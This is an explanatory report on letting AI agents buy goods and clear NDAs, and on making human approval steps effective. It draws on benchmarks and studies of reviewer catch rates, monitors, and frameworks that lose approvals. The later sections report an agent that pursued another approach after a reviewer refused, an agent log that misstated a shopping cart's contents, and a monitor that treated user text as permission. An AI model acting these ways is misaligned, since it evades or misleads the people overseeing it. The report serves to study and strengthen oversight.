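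American Express has announced that it will protect eligible customers who use certain agents from charges caused by an agent's error. This may not help a customer whose agent did what he asked at a price he hadn't ruled out.

### Where a person should decide

A person should approve each new supplier, because that one decision covers every later order. The agent can collect the documents, but the person should confirm the supplier's identity through a public register or a contact that the supplier didn't provide. Zhang points out that a single international order can involve an American buyer, a supplier under EU law, an Asian carrier and a payment through another country. He wants the system to apply the right cancellation terms before the agent commits. At first, the company can set a low cap on total spending with the new supplier, then raise it after a few good deliveries.

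Every change to a supplier's bank details also needs human review. In a common fraud, someone sends a message in a supplier's name giving a new account, so that the next payment goes there. An employee should call the supplier on a number already on file, never one from the message, and the payment system should hold the money until the supplier confirms the change. If the call costs $10, catches nine in ten frauds and protects a $20,000 payment, it saves money on average when more than about one request in 1,800 is fraudulent.

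For commitments that run over time, the limit should apply to everything the company would owe up to the first date it can leave. The cleaning contract therefore counts as $116,400 and goes to a person for review. Some promises, such as buying from only one supplier, have no price, so the system has to look for them by type. It also has to look for contracts that renew automatically, because the agent may have to cancel months before the renewal date.

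The last group is purchases outside the catalogue, which is the list of items and prices the company has already agreed with its suppliers. A person should ask who needs the item and whether the company already has something suitable. Those questions would probably have prevented the egg order. Reviewing every $15 cable would cost more than it saves, so the company can allow a small monthly total of unreviewed purchases for cheap items from suppliers it has already approved. If employees keep asking for the same cable, the buyer can agree a price and add it to the catalogue.

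## Clearing low-risk contracts

A confidentiality agreement usually has no price, so a spending limit can't restrict an agent that reviews one. The agent has to compare the agreement's wording with the company's playbook, then either clear it (find it fit to sign as it stands) or hand it to a lawyer.

### From the first page to a decision

Suppose a manufacturer wants to show a shop the drawings of an unreleased kettle and sends its own NDA for the shop to sign. The agent first works out what the document is and whether the shop is disclosing or receiving information. The title may not help, because an NDA may be titled "Cooperation terms". The shop's role matters because a broad promise of secrecy protects whoever discloses information and burdens whoever receives it. Here only the manufacturer discloses anything, so the shop wants the promise to be narrow.

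The agent then finds every passage in the contract on each subject the playbook covers. The contract's duration, for example, may be on the last page or inside a definition. The agent marks each term as acceptable, acceptable with changes or unacceptable, and it needs a fourth option for terms it can't place. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for AI-built business software, includes such an option. The software reviews 50 commercial contracts, each under one of four company policies, and separately lists any clauses that are too ambiguous to rule on.

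The kettle agreement's three-year term is within the playbook's five-year limit, its governing law is on the approved list, and its promise to return the drawings is standard.

The agent also has to check for missing terms. The playbook requires an NDA to state why the parties are sharing information, and this one doesn't. An agent that only classifies the clauses it finds will miss the omission, so it has to work from a list of what an NDA must contain. *The Contract Review Benchmark* (2026), by the contract-review vendor LegalOn, describes general-purpose models making this mistake by treating the existence of an NDA as implying a purpose.

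Next, the agent proposes changes. For a routine NDA, it is safer for the agent to insert wording that the company's lawyers have already approved than to write a new clause. *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (2026) found that confidentiality clauses written by models often failed to state which duties continue after the agreement ends. LawNext's *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025) reports that the best of 13 AI tools produced a reliable first draft 73.3 percent of the time, and lawyers 56.7 percent.

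If the manufacturer returns a revised draft, the agent has to repeat the whole check, because the manufacturer may have accepted the new purpose clause and changed something else.

### A definition that widens liability

The kettle agreement defines confidential information as anything the manufacturer tells the shop, in writing or orally. That covers every email and phone call as well as the drawings, even though the definition looks routine.

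Malik, Singh and Azad (2026), researchers at Fujitsu, use a definition like this to show how their NDA reviewer works. They call it PolicyGuard, but it is a different system from the refund checker of that name. A language model answers narrow questions about the text, and ordinary code combines the answers. For the kettle agreement, the answers would be:

| Question about the definition | Answer |
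|---|---|
| Does it include written information? | Yes |
| Must written information be marked confidential? | No |
| Does it include spoken information? | Yes |
| Must someone confirm spoken information in writing? | No |
| Does the agreement waive marking altogether? | No |

The code flags the definition if it covers written information without requiring it to be marked, if it covers spoken information without requiring written confirmation, or if the agreement waives marking. The kettle definition meets the first two conditions. An earlier version of the rule lacked the third condition, so it depended too much on the playbook's own wording.

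The flag warns that the shop will struggle to keep track of what is secret. It doesn't mention liability, which is covered by a clause four pages later, where the shop promises to compensate the manufacturer for all losses from any disclosure of confidential information. The playbook allows this promise because it was written with drawings marked confidential in mind. Under this contract's definition, if a buyer hears on the phone that the kettle is running late and mentions it to another supplier, the manufacturer may be able to claim its losses from the shop.

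A reviewer who reads the clauses separately might find each one tolerable. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't check whether its findings on different clauses fit together, because it has no shared record of the parties, obligations and exceptions across a contract. A lawyer can add a rule for this combination, for example that any agreement with a broad definition and unlimited compensation goes to legal, but combinations nobody has thought of will still get through.

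The agent could propose limiting the definition to information that is marked confidential, or that the manufacturer says aloud and then confirms in writing within ten days. If the manufacturer refuses, a lawyer has to decide whether seeing the kettle early is worth the risk.

### Missed problems and false alarms

Malik and colleagues tested their system on 95 guidelines from one company's playbook and five real NDAs, which makes 475 pairs of guideline and contract. The company's legal team produced or verified the right answers. The contract broke the guideline in only about 64 pairs, so a program that always answered "complies" would have been right 86.5 percent of the time. GPT-4.1, given the guideline and the contract and simply asked for a verdict, was right 75.8 percent of the time.

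That accuracy figure doesn't distinguish missed problems, which can end up in a signed contract, from false alarms, which waste a lawyer's time. When prompted directly, GPT-4.1 caught an average of 68 percent of the violations in each agreement, and only 31 percent of its alarms were correct. Fujitsu's system, using the same model, caught 81 percent, and 68 percent of its alarms were correct. These rates imply about 18 false alarms per agreement for GPT-4.1 alone and about four for Fujitsu's system.

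Fujitsu's system was also more consistent. Over ten runs with the model's deliberate randomness turned off, 97 percent of its decisions were the same every time. GPT-4.1's accuracy was 7 points lower when a decision counted as correct only if it was right in all ten runs. Rewriting the guidelines as explicit conditions and adding them to the prompt raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76 to 84 percent, nearly half of the total improvement. A company can therefore improve accuracy a lot by clarifying its playbook before it buys anything.

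Part of the advantage might disappear with a better model. Malik and colleagues tested Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general workspace for documents, on 40 of the guidelines and four of the NDAs. With Opus 4.6, it was right 85.0 percent of the time, compared with 87.1 percent for Fujitsu's system with the older Sonnet 4.5, a difference of about three decisions out of 160. All of these figures come from researchers testing their own system on one company's playbook.

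They also apply to single guidelines, while a company clears whole agreements. The agent will almost certainly flag an agreement with 14 violations, even if it misses several of them. It is most likely to wrongly clear an agreement with a single serious flaw.

False alarms also add up, but they hold back acceptable agreements. Fujitsu's system wrongly flagged about 5 percent of the guidelines that an agreement satisfied. If those errors were independent, an agreement that satisfied all 95 guidelines would get through without an alarm less than 1 percent of the time, so a rule that clears only agreements with no alarms would clear almost nothing. A company therefore has to decide which guidelines can stop an agreement and which are only preferences. Each of the five NDAs in the test broke at least five guidelines, so a company that treated all 95 as essential would have cleared none of them,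 even with an agent that made no errors.

### Other tests of contract review

*ContractEval* (Liu, Li et al., 2025) asked 19 models 4,128 questions about 102 commercial contracts, such as whether a contract grants a licence. For 70 percent of the questions, the contract had no relevant clause. When there was a relevant clause, GPT-4.1 wrongly answered "no related clause" only 7 percent of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 1 percent. But the published scores imply that each model returned the full clause only about 70 percent of the time. They also imply that when there was no relevant clause, GPT-4.1 still produced one for about one in five questions, and Gemini for nearly half. An agent that rarely misses a clause may therefore still quote only part of it, or report a safeguard that the contract doesn't contain.

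A vendor's catch rate means little without its false-alarm rate, because a tool can catch every flaw by flagging everything. In *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) planted flaws such as omissions and misused terms in more than 7,500 contracts. On one of their two collections, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught more than 90 percent of most types of flaw, but about half of its alarms were false and its overall accuracy was no better than chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a small model from 2025, and larger ones should do better.

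Newer models still miss many small errors in contracts. *ContractScrub* tests models on the final check before signing, when lawyers look for misused terms and wrong references. Only one leading model found more than 60 percent of the errors, averaged across categories. The test's 44 contracts contain 689 undefined capitalised terms and 130 references to the wrong party, according to *Thomson* (2026), which also uses the test. Many such errors are harmless, but a company wrongly named in a liability clause may have to pay.

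*XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) tested how well models could list the risks and negotiation points for a client in Japanese contract clauses. Claude Opus covered 47.5 percent of the points on a checklist based on official commentary, and open models covered 17 to 27 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 graded the answers and may have favoured those from a Claude model. Some of the missed points would only have won the client better terms, so a missed point doesn't necessarily mean that nobody should sign the contract.

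Few studies compare AI directly with lawyers. In 2018 the vendor LawGeex reported that its software scored 94 percent on five NDAs, while lawyers scored 85 percent, according to the Law Gazette. The lawyers took an average of 92 minutes, and the software took 26 seconds. *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers* (2024) used ten procurement contracts and a playbook. Both comparisons are now mainly of historical interest.

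A more recent comparison comes from the vendor Ivo (2026). An experienced lawyer from a large American firm, Ivo's product and Claude for Word each reviewed the same 19 contracts, and three other lawyers scored the reviews without knowing who had produced them. Out of 10, the lawyer averaged 4.56, Ivo's product 4.52 and Claude for Word 3.50. A score of about 4.5 suggests that the judges found plenty to criticise in the work of both the lawyer and Ivo's product, although Ivo calls it a high level of quality. The score combines spotting problems with formatting and comments, so it doesn't show how many bad clauses each reviewer missed. The comparison also included only one lawyer, who can't represent the profession.

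It would be better to have several lawyers mark up each contract. ContractBench, which Ivo and the data company micro1 released in October 2026, does this with 350 review tasks and five lawyers, according to *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026). A company can do the same with 50 of its own agreements. If its lawyers disagree about a clause, the company needs to revise its playbook before anyone can say the agent got that clause wrong.

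### A thousand agreements

Suppose a company receives 1,000 agreements a year, and 80 of them are unacceptable, meaning that a careful lawyer would not let the company sign them unchanged. Suppose also that the agent catches 90 percent of these, or 72, and wrongly flags 15 percent of the other 920, or 138. Lawyers then read the 210 flagged agreements. The agent clears the remaining 790, of which 8 are unacceptable.

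Whether 8 bad agreements are too many depends on what they cost and on what it would cost to find them. The company can usually make the agent stricter, so that it catches more bad agreements but also wrongly flags more good ones. The table is based on the assumptions that a lawyer's review costs €50 and that lawyers recognise every bad agreement they read. The last column shows the cost of the extra reviews per extra bad agreement found, compared with the row above.

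| Setting | Lawyers read | Agent clears | Bad ones cleared | Cost per extra bad agreement found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient: catches 80%, wrongly flags 5% | 110 | 890 | 16 | €86 |
| Middle: catches 90%, wrongly flags 15% | 210 | 790 | 8 | €625 |
| Strict: catches 95%, wrongly flags 40% | 444 | 556 | 4 | €2,925 |
| Lawyers read everything | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | €6,950 |

If a bad agreement costs the company €1,500 on average, the middle setting is the best of the four. At €5,000 the strict setting is better, and above €6,950 lawyers should read everything. If lawyers recognise only half of the bad agreements they read, every figure in the last column doubles.

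The average may depend almost entirely on one agreement. If seven of the eight never lead to a dispute and the eighth costs €400,000, the average is €50,000, and clearing any of them without a lawyer was a mistake. The company can't learn this from a year of experience, because most years will pass without such a dispute. It has to estimate the most each of the eight could have cost, and then bar the agent from clearing agreements that could cost a very large amount.

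Bad agreements also accumulate. If a company clears eight a year and each one binds it for five years, it will eventually have about 40 in force.

The share of bad agreements among those the agent clears also depends on how many bad ones come in. If a new sales campaign brings in more contracts on customers' own forms and the number of unacceptable ones rises from 80 to 200, 20 of the 700 agreements the agent clears are bad. That share has almost tripled, even though the agent's catch rate and false-alarm rate haven't changed.

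### What makes a contract low-risk

Companies often let agents clear only "low-risk" contracts. Mint's *AI Tool of the Week*, which describes Anthropic's legal tools, gives an example of how a team might sort NDAs. Mutual agreements lasting two or three years get standard approval, one-way agreements lasting four or five go to a lawyer, and perpetual ones or those with fixed damages go to full negotiation. These are sensible signals, but each can be wrong about a particular contract:

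| Criterion | What suggests low risk | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Type | A mutual NDA or a standard order form | A ban on competing, or a licence to use the shared information |
| Value | A small fee | Liability far above the fee |
| Duration | It ends within two years | Automatic renewal, or duties that continue afterwards |
| Counterparty | A supplier the company knows well | A supplier that also works for a competitor |
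| Personal data | The contract doesn't involve any | Support staff who can open customer records |
| Governing law | The company's home law | A clause that sends disputes to a court abroad |
| Template | The company's own form | A small change to one sentence |

The most useful criterion is whether the contract matches the company's template, because ordinary code can check that. If the other side returns the company's NDA with only the names, date and signature filled in, a text comparison proves that nothing else has changed, and the company can clear it without a language model. If one sentence has changed, the agent or a lawyer can review that sentence and whatever depends on it.

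Suppose 600 of the 1,000 agreements are on the company's own form and 12 of those are unacceptable, while the other 400 include the remaining 68 unacceptable ones. If lawyers read all 400 and the agent handles the rest at its middle setting, it clears 501 agreements, of which about one is unacceptable. Compared with letting the agent clear both groups at that setting, lawyers read 289 more agreements and find about seven more unacceptable ones, at a cost of roughly €2,100 each. Using the strict setting on both groups would have cost €2,925 for each extra one found and still let four through. In this example, limiting which agreements the agent may clear uses lawyers' time better than applying a stricter setting to all of them.

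Value is probably the least reliable criterion, although it is the easiest to put into a system. The price is what the company pays if all goes well, and it may owe or lose more if something goes wrong. Roy Choudhury and colleagues cite the American case of Perini, where a contract lacked a waiver of consequential damages, which are indirect losses from a breach, such as a customer's lost profits. The omission led to a liability of $14.5 million, more than 20 times the contract's fee. A spending limit based on the fee would have treated the contract as far smaller.

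Even an everyday purchase can expose a company to losses much larger than its price. A mailing tool for €20 a month may hold the names and addresses of every customer. If the supplier leaks them and its contract limits compensation to one month's fee, the company can recover only €20. A free trial can involve as much data as the paid version, but it would pass any price limit on the contracts an agent may clear.

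A contract should count as low-risk only if it passes every criterion. With a points system, a short duration and a familiar supplier could outweigh access to customer data. Code should combine the results for each criterion, because general-purpose models often mark a two-part requirement as met when the contract satisfies only one part, according to LegalOn. LegalOn sells a competing product, and it gave its rivals all 21 guidelines at once while its own system checked them one by one. Its rankings therefore don't show whether its legal training helps, but its list of typical failures is a good starting point for a company's own tests.

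### Clearing and signing

Clearing an agreement means judging its wording. Signing it commits the company, so whoever signs also has to know whether the company wants the deal. The kettle NDA might satisfy the playbook after a few changes, but the shop still shouldn't sign if its own designers are working on a similar kettle. The manufacturer could later accuse the shop of copying the drawings, and an agent couldn't detect this risk from the agreement.

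The agent that clears contracts should not be able to sign them, just as an agent that orders goods should not be able to record their delivery. A company that already assigns signers by type of contract can keep the same signers.

An office manager who signs 790 cleared agreements a year won't reread their liability clauses, so the signature isn't a second legal review. The manager can be expected to know who the other party is, why the company needs the agreement and whether anything about the deal is unusual. Code can check that the document to be signed is identical to the version the agent cleared. Without this check, the company could sign a text that someone changed after clearance, or an earlier draft attached by mistake.

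### What companies use today

Several vendors now sell software that clears agreements without a lawyer. In August 2026 Ivo (2026) announced Collaborate, which checks each incoming agreement against the customer's playbook and can send low-risk ones straight to signature. Ivo names IBM, Meta and Canva as customers, but not as users of Collaborate, which had a waiting list at the time. The announcement doesn't include error rates.

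Docusign, which sells contract and e-signature software, lets staff outside the legal department handle routine agreements with less central oversight. IDM's *Docusign Adds AI Assistant to Speed Contract Reviews* reports the company's claim that its own lawyers save up to 15 minutes per NDA. Those lawyers still review the agreement, so the time saved is not evidence that they can be left out. Dynamic Business' *Tech Tuesday*, a guide to 49 products, states that such tools can approve compliant agreements without human involvement, but this does not show how well they do it.

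Other vendors keep a person in the process. Spellbook's software reviews each contract before a lawyer opens it, then routes it to the right person, according to *Spellbook Builds on Its AI Foundation* (Keane, 2026). Ironclad doesn't automatically send its suggested edits to the other side. Workday's *Agentic Contract Review and Redlining Is Here* describes an agent that explains each edit so a person can approve it. Walmart's software does negotiate without human approval, but over terms for frequently purchased goods rather than confidentiality or liability clauses.

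Negotiating wording is harder than checking it. RedlineBench is a test of multi-round negotiations over software contracts. According to micro1, a proposed edit in the test has to be legally correct and follow the client's business instructions, but also suit the client's bargaining position and have some chance of acceptance. An agent that insists on every preference in the playbook could delay a €500 contract for weeks. For low-risk agreements, the company can let the agent offer one or two approved alternatives and then pass the case to a person.

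### Lawyers' duties

A lawyer who lets an agent clear contracts remains responsible for its use. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 5.3, which US states adopt in their own versions, requires lawyers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that non-lawyers who assist them act in line with the lawyers' professional duties. The association's Formal Opinion 512, from 2024, applies this rule to generative AI. Under the opinion, how much a lawyer has to check depends on the tool and the task. In one of its examples, a lawyer who has tested a tool's summaries on a smaller set of contracts may not have to read the full set.

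Lawyers may be able to clear agreements without reading each one, but only if they have good reason to trust the tool on that kind of agreement. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that published research can't give them that reason. The few studies it found measure different things, such as invented citations and whether law professors prefer an AI's answers, and the tools change quickly, so a lawyer can't use the studies to judge a particular tool on the matter at hand.

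To produce that evidence, the lawyer has to test the agent on the company's own agreements and playbook and keep the results. A vendor's average across leases, clinical trial agreements and NDAs isn't enough. The lawyer should also record which agreements the agent may clear, who approved this and when the last test took place. If the vendor replaces the underlying model, the old test no longer covers the tool in use.

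The duty still applies when a salesperson runs the tool. If the legal department wrote the playbook and decided that contracts the tool marks green can be signed, its lawyers have effectively given that advice on every contract marked green. They also have to protect confidential information. Malik and colleagues left one of their five NDAs out of the comparison with Claude Cowork because the company could not share it with an outside system. Ordinary contracts may contain similar restrictions, so the lawyer should find out where the vendor stores contracts and whether it trains models on them.

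### Playbook changes, unfamiliar clauses and signatures

A lawyer's time has the most effect when spent on the playbook, because a change there applies to every later agreement. IntelAgree (2026), another vendor, lets its agent create and edit playbook rules but requires a person to confirm each change before the system saves it. This is a sensible minimum, but before confirming, the lawyer should also run the new rule on a few dozen past agreements to see which decisions change.

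Malik and colleagues describe three cases that show why a wrong result doesn't always call for a new rule. In the first, a question about whether someone had to mark information included the words "at the time of disclosure", which added a deadline the company had never wanted. Rewording the question fixed this. In the second, the model answered every question correctly but the code combined the answers too broadly, so the developers changed the formula and tested it on several kinds of clause. In the third, the rule worked as intended, but lawyers decided the clause needed no action in that particular agreement. They recorded an exception and left the rule unchanged, because narrowing it could have let a bad clause through later.

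A lawyer should also see any clause that the playbook doesn't cover. A system that looks up the relevant text for each rule can easily miss a paragraph that no rule applies to. If the kettle manufacturer adds a promise that the shop won't sell competing kettles for a year, and the playbook has no rule on exclusivity, the agreement can pass every check. The agent should therefore match each paragraph to a subject in the playbook and send the agreement to a lawyer if any paragraph doesn't match. The lawyer can then decide whether to add a rule, so that the same clause doesn't need a lawyer every time.

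The signer needs a short summary rather than the full list of checks. It should state who the other party is, what the company promises, how long the promise lasts, the most the company could owe and whether the agent changed anything. For the kettle NDA, one line would read "no limit on what we could owe", which a signer with no legal training would understand. The signer should be able to send the agreement to a lawyer without giving a reason. Signers will still accept some bad agreements, and lawyers can find some of these later by rereading a sample.

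## Making an approval step work

An approval step can fail because the reviewer agrees with the agent when it is wrong, or because the software loses the reviewer's correct decision or acts against it. A company has to test for both, because a careful reviewer is of little use if the system pays a refund the reviewer rejected. Sums without a named source are illustrations.

### How often reviewers notice a mistake

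The earlier break-even examples mostly assumed a reviewer who catches 70 percent of the agent's errors. A recent study of programmers found a far lower rate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes 1,053 paid testers who worked with the company's coding agent, which asked for permission before running commands. Partway through each session, one request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

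If a refund clerk caught 13.6 percent of errors, the break-even amount for damaged items would rise from €214 to about €1,100. At 5 percent, it would be €3,000.

These figures come from a vendor, Anthropic, which published them to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with an automatic check. The testers also weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose. A clerk reading about a broken lamp may do better than a programmer reading a line of code. But a company that hasn't measured its reviewers' catch rate has no good reason to assume it is 70 percent.

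Anthropic reports that people approve 97 percent of its coding agent's permission requests in ordinary use. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 98 percent of proposals from an agent that is right 98 percent of the time. Users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent submits before starting a task, which is more informative. Some of them probably just prefer a different plan, but they evidently consider the one they are shown. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

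### When a reviewer makes decisions worse

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured how well people, an AI system and the two together did the same task. It reports differences in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. On average, the combination did 0.64 better than people alone but 0.23 worse than the better of the two alone. On tasks with a fixed set of options, a category that includes approving or refusing a refund, the shortfall was 0.27.

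When people were better at the task than the AI, the two together beat either alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same setup for different tasks. The AI was right 73 percent of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People were right about the reviews 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI. They were right about the birds 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI. The researchers suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

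The pattern also holds for newer systems. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents collect and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work.

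This is another reason to give the clerk information the agent lacks. People can improve on a model's decisions, as the players in the inventory experiment did when they set each order themselves. The averages also don't weight mistakes by their cost, so a reviewer who wrongly delays some small refunds but stops one fraudulent €20,000 payment could still be worth having.

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies require. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches correct at three times the true rate. American judges, by contrast, often overruled algorithms that recommended releasing defendants, and typically made the outcome worse. So a reviewer who often disagrees with the agent isn't necessarily doing a better job than one who rarely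 does.

Green also argues that these policies create a false sense of security and shift blame from the managers who chose the system to the employee who operates it. The evidence predates today's agents, and it is harder to establish the right decision about bail than about a refund for a late parcel. But Green's remedy of requiring evidence that human oversight works before relying on it also suits companies.

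### Testing the usual remedies

Companies can try to raise the catch rate by sending reviewers fewer requests. The fall from 17 to 5 percent in Anthropic's study supports this, although even the early rate was low. Too many requests can also lead people to stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the software was approving actions automatically, a setting some users choose to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session.

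The choice of agent also affects how many cases people must review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2 percent of its cases and the other 29.6 percent.

Another remedy is to show the source records next to the proposal. In 31 of the reports of damaged files, the approval request showed the command but not its effect on the files. A refund request that shows only an order number and a button has the same defect. The records should come directly from the company's systems, because the agent's account of its own work may be wrong.

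*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a web-browsing agent that recorded in its log that it had added three items to a shopping cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart contained only two.

The researchers then tried several ways of presenting the agent's work, with 12 people in each study. People found the most errors when the screen listed the task's requirements, fewer when it cited sources, and the fewest when it showed a flowchart of the agent's steps. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. With the final design, participants found errors faster but were hardly more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed one. The samples are small, but the results are a reason to judge a new screen by the errors people catch and not by how much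 they like it.

Reviewers also need records that could prove the agent wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent and confidently missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks that couldn't reveal them. In a refund claim for a dented coffee machine, rereading the customer's message is a generic check, while the carrier's damage report could show whether the agent was right.

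The agent's explanation helps reviewers less. In the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, AI help improved people's performance more when it included explanations, but the researchers call this result exploratory. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. It therefore seems safer to have the agent list facts than argue for its answer.

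Some companies may want reviewers to judge a case before they see the agent's answer. Green reports from experiments with judges, law students and others that people give more weight to whatever an algorithm emphasises, often without noticing. Judging the case first might reduce this effect, but those experiments don't show that it does. This approach also takes longer, and somebody still has to settle disagreements. A company could reserve it for cases that depend on judgment, plus a random tenth of the rest, and use the disagreements to find out whether the reviewer or the agent is usually right.

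Planted errors are the best way to measure the catch rate. The company puts a wrong proposal in the queue, makes sure the payment system will block it even if the reviewer approves it, and records the reviewer's decision. If reviewers catch 14 of 20, the estimate is 70 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be between 48 and 86 percent, so the company should combine several months of results. The planted errors should resemble the agent's real mistakes, since reviewers will catch obvious ones too easily. The company should also plant some correct proposals that look odd, to see how often reviewers wrongly overturn them.

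Planted errors may not keep reviewers alert. Anthropic's testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what, and most still approved a dangerous command.

Reviewers need time and authority to do the job. A clerk with 300 refunds and seven working hours has 84 seconds for each, about a third of the four minutes in the earlier examples. If approving takes one click and refusing takes a written justification, a clerk in a hurry will approve. But time and authority aren't enough. Judges have full authority to overrule an algorithm and often do it badly. Green cites research in which over-reliance persisted even after training and explicit instructions to verify.

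A company can also use software to look for the errors that people miss. Anthropic's automatic check, which is itself a language model, blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught only six that it had allowed, so using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a smaller, earlier test in which the check did somewhat worse, missing 17 percent of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In the cases it missed, it had usually detected the danger but treated something the user had written as permission. A refund checker could make the same mistake by treating a customer's agreement to "a refund" as agreement to half the price.

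The 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this doesn't prove that dividing the work caused the improvement.

### Does the software obey the decision?

Even the right decision has no effect if it doesn't reach the payment system. To find where decisions get lost, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, tested the model, the framework that pauses and restarts it, and the workflow that passes the decision on to other systems.

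The researchers tested three models on simulated retail tasks such as cancelling an order or changing an address. Each model handled 100 cases twice, once after an approval and once after a rejection. The researchers checked the shop's database, rather than the agent's reply, to see whether each action had been carried out. The models completed 293 of the 300 approved actions and none of the 300 rejected ones.

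Some of the seven unfinished cases were clear mistakes. In one, GPT-6.1-Sol had approval to cancel two orders, but it cancelled one and asked again about the other. But it was arguably right to stop in another case, where it asked about a price difference that the customer hadn't yet seen.

The frameworks caused far more trouble. CrewAI, a popular framework for building agents, failed to carry out 336 of 672 approved actions after a pause, though it blocked all 672 rejected ones. It had stored the approvals, but under certain conditions, such as when the workflow had split into parallel branches, it never put the approved step back on its list of work. After Deng and colleagues repaired the scheduling, CrewAI carried out all 672 approved actions.

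The 50 percent failure rate comes from 42 tasks repeated under many conditions, some of which always triggered the fault, so it doesn't mean that half of all approvals in CrewAI disappear. But a company whose workflow meets those conditions could lose every approval.

Google's Agent Development Kit had a different fault. When a reviewer approved two cancellations in one combined reply, the framework carried out only one, in all three tasks and with all three models. It carried out both when the reviewer approved them in separate replies. A company that groups requests to reduce its reviewers' work should check that every approved item in the group is carried out.

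Deng and colleagues examined public workflow templates for n8n, a tool that lets people connect applications by drawing a diagram. They could compare approval with rejection in 59 workflows, and four of these acted after a rejection. Three never checked which button the reviewer had pressed, and went on to send a customer a reply, queue a video for production and publish a social media post. The fourth followed its rejection branch, but that branch recorded the status as "Approved".

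The four failures show that an approval box in a diagram doesn't prove that a reviewer has control. They don't show how common the problem is in companies, because the researchers chose templates with approval steps they could interpret.

A company can run the same test on a copy of its own system by approving one refund, rejecting an identical one and checking the payment record for both. It needs to test both decisions because an agent that never issues refunds would pass the rejection test, and one that always issues them would pass the approval test. It should repeat the test with a pause, a restart and two simultaneous requests, and again after every software update.

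A rejection also has to cover other ways of getting the same result. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent continued with another approach. If a reviewer rejects a €600 refund, an agent might offer €600 in store credit or three payments of €200 instead. The stored refusal that stops repeated claims can also prevent this if the payment system checks it before issuing anything of value.

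### When the facts change after approval

Suppose a clerk approves a €600 refund at 10:00. At 10:20 the customer's bank reverses the original charge, and at 10:30 the agent pays the refund. The customer has now received €1,200, although the clerk's decision was correct when she made it.

Deng and colleagues produced a similar failure in a simulated bank with another framework, Agno. A reviewer approved a transfer on condition that a certain reserve stayed in the account. Another authorised payment then used part of the money. The transfer still went through in all four trials with each of the three models. In a related test, the reviewer withdrew approval for one transfer and approved a different one, but the framework carried out the old transfer before it processed the new message.

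Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, propose tying each approval to exactly what the reviewer saw. When a case needs approval, the system saves a copy of the evidence and notes the version of the policy. The reviewer's decision goes into a log that nobody can alter afterwards. Only one program has the credentials to carry out the action, and the agent doesn't control it. Before acting, that program checks four conditions:

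1. The case went through the approval step required for its route through the workflow.
2. The reviewer decided under the policy version, and with the earlier log entries, that the system fixed when the case began.
3. The action is identical to the one approved, including any change the reviewer made.
4. If the system is reusing an earlier approval or applying an automatic rule, that reuse or rule is valid for this case.

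If a condition fails, the program blocks the action and sends the case back for another check or a new review. It checks the third condition by comparing digital fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from a document's content. If anyone changes €600 to €660 after approval, the fingerprints no longer match.

The four conditions might not stop the double refund, because at 10:30 the amount, policy and approval are unchanged and only the bank's record is different. So the payment system also has to check the live refund total and any card disputes just before it pays. The design fixes the policy version at the start, so a rule that changes at noon doesn't affect requests already waiting. If the new rule should apply to them, someone has to withdraw and resubmit them.

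Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the design only on reconstructed records of code reviews, translations and writing suggestions, not on live approvals. One result is a warning about the fourth condition. When a rule let short, apparently low-risk translations skip review, the outcome differed from the recorded human decision in about 63 percent of the cases the rule added. The researchers could trace these differences to the rule through the log. A rule that lets "routine" refunds skip approval needs the same kind of test on past cases before it is used.

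### How rarely public workflows include a person

Many workflows have no approval step. In *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026) analysed 6,003 public n8n workflows that use language models. Only 167 (2.78 percent) put a person between the model and an outside action, such as sending an email or updating a database. In 26.52 percent, the model's output led straight to such an action. In another 41.80 percent, the output first passed through an automatic step, such as a condition or a format check.

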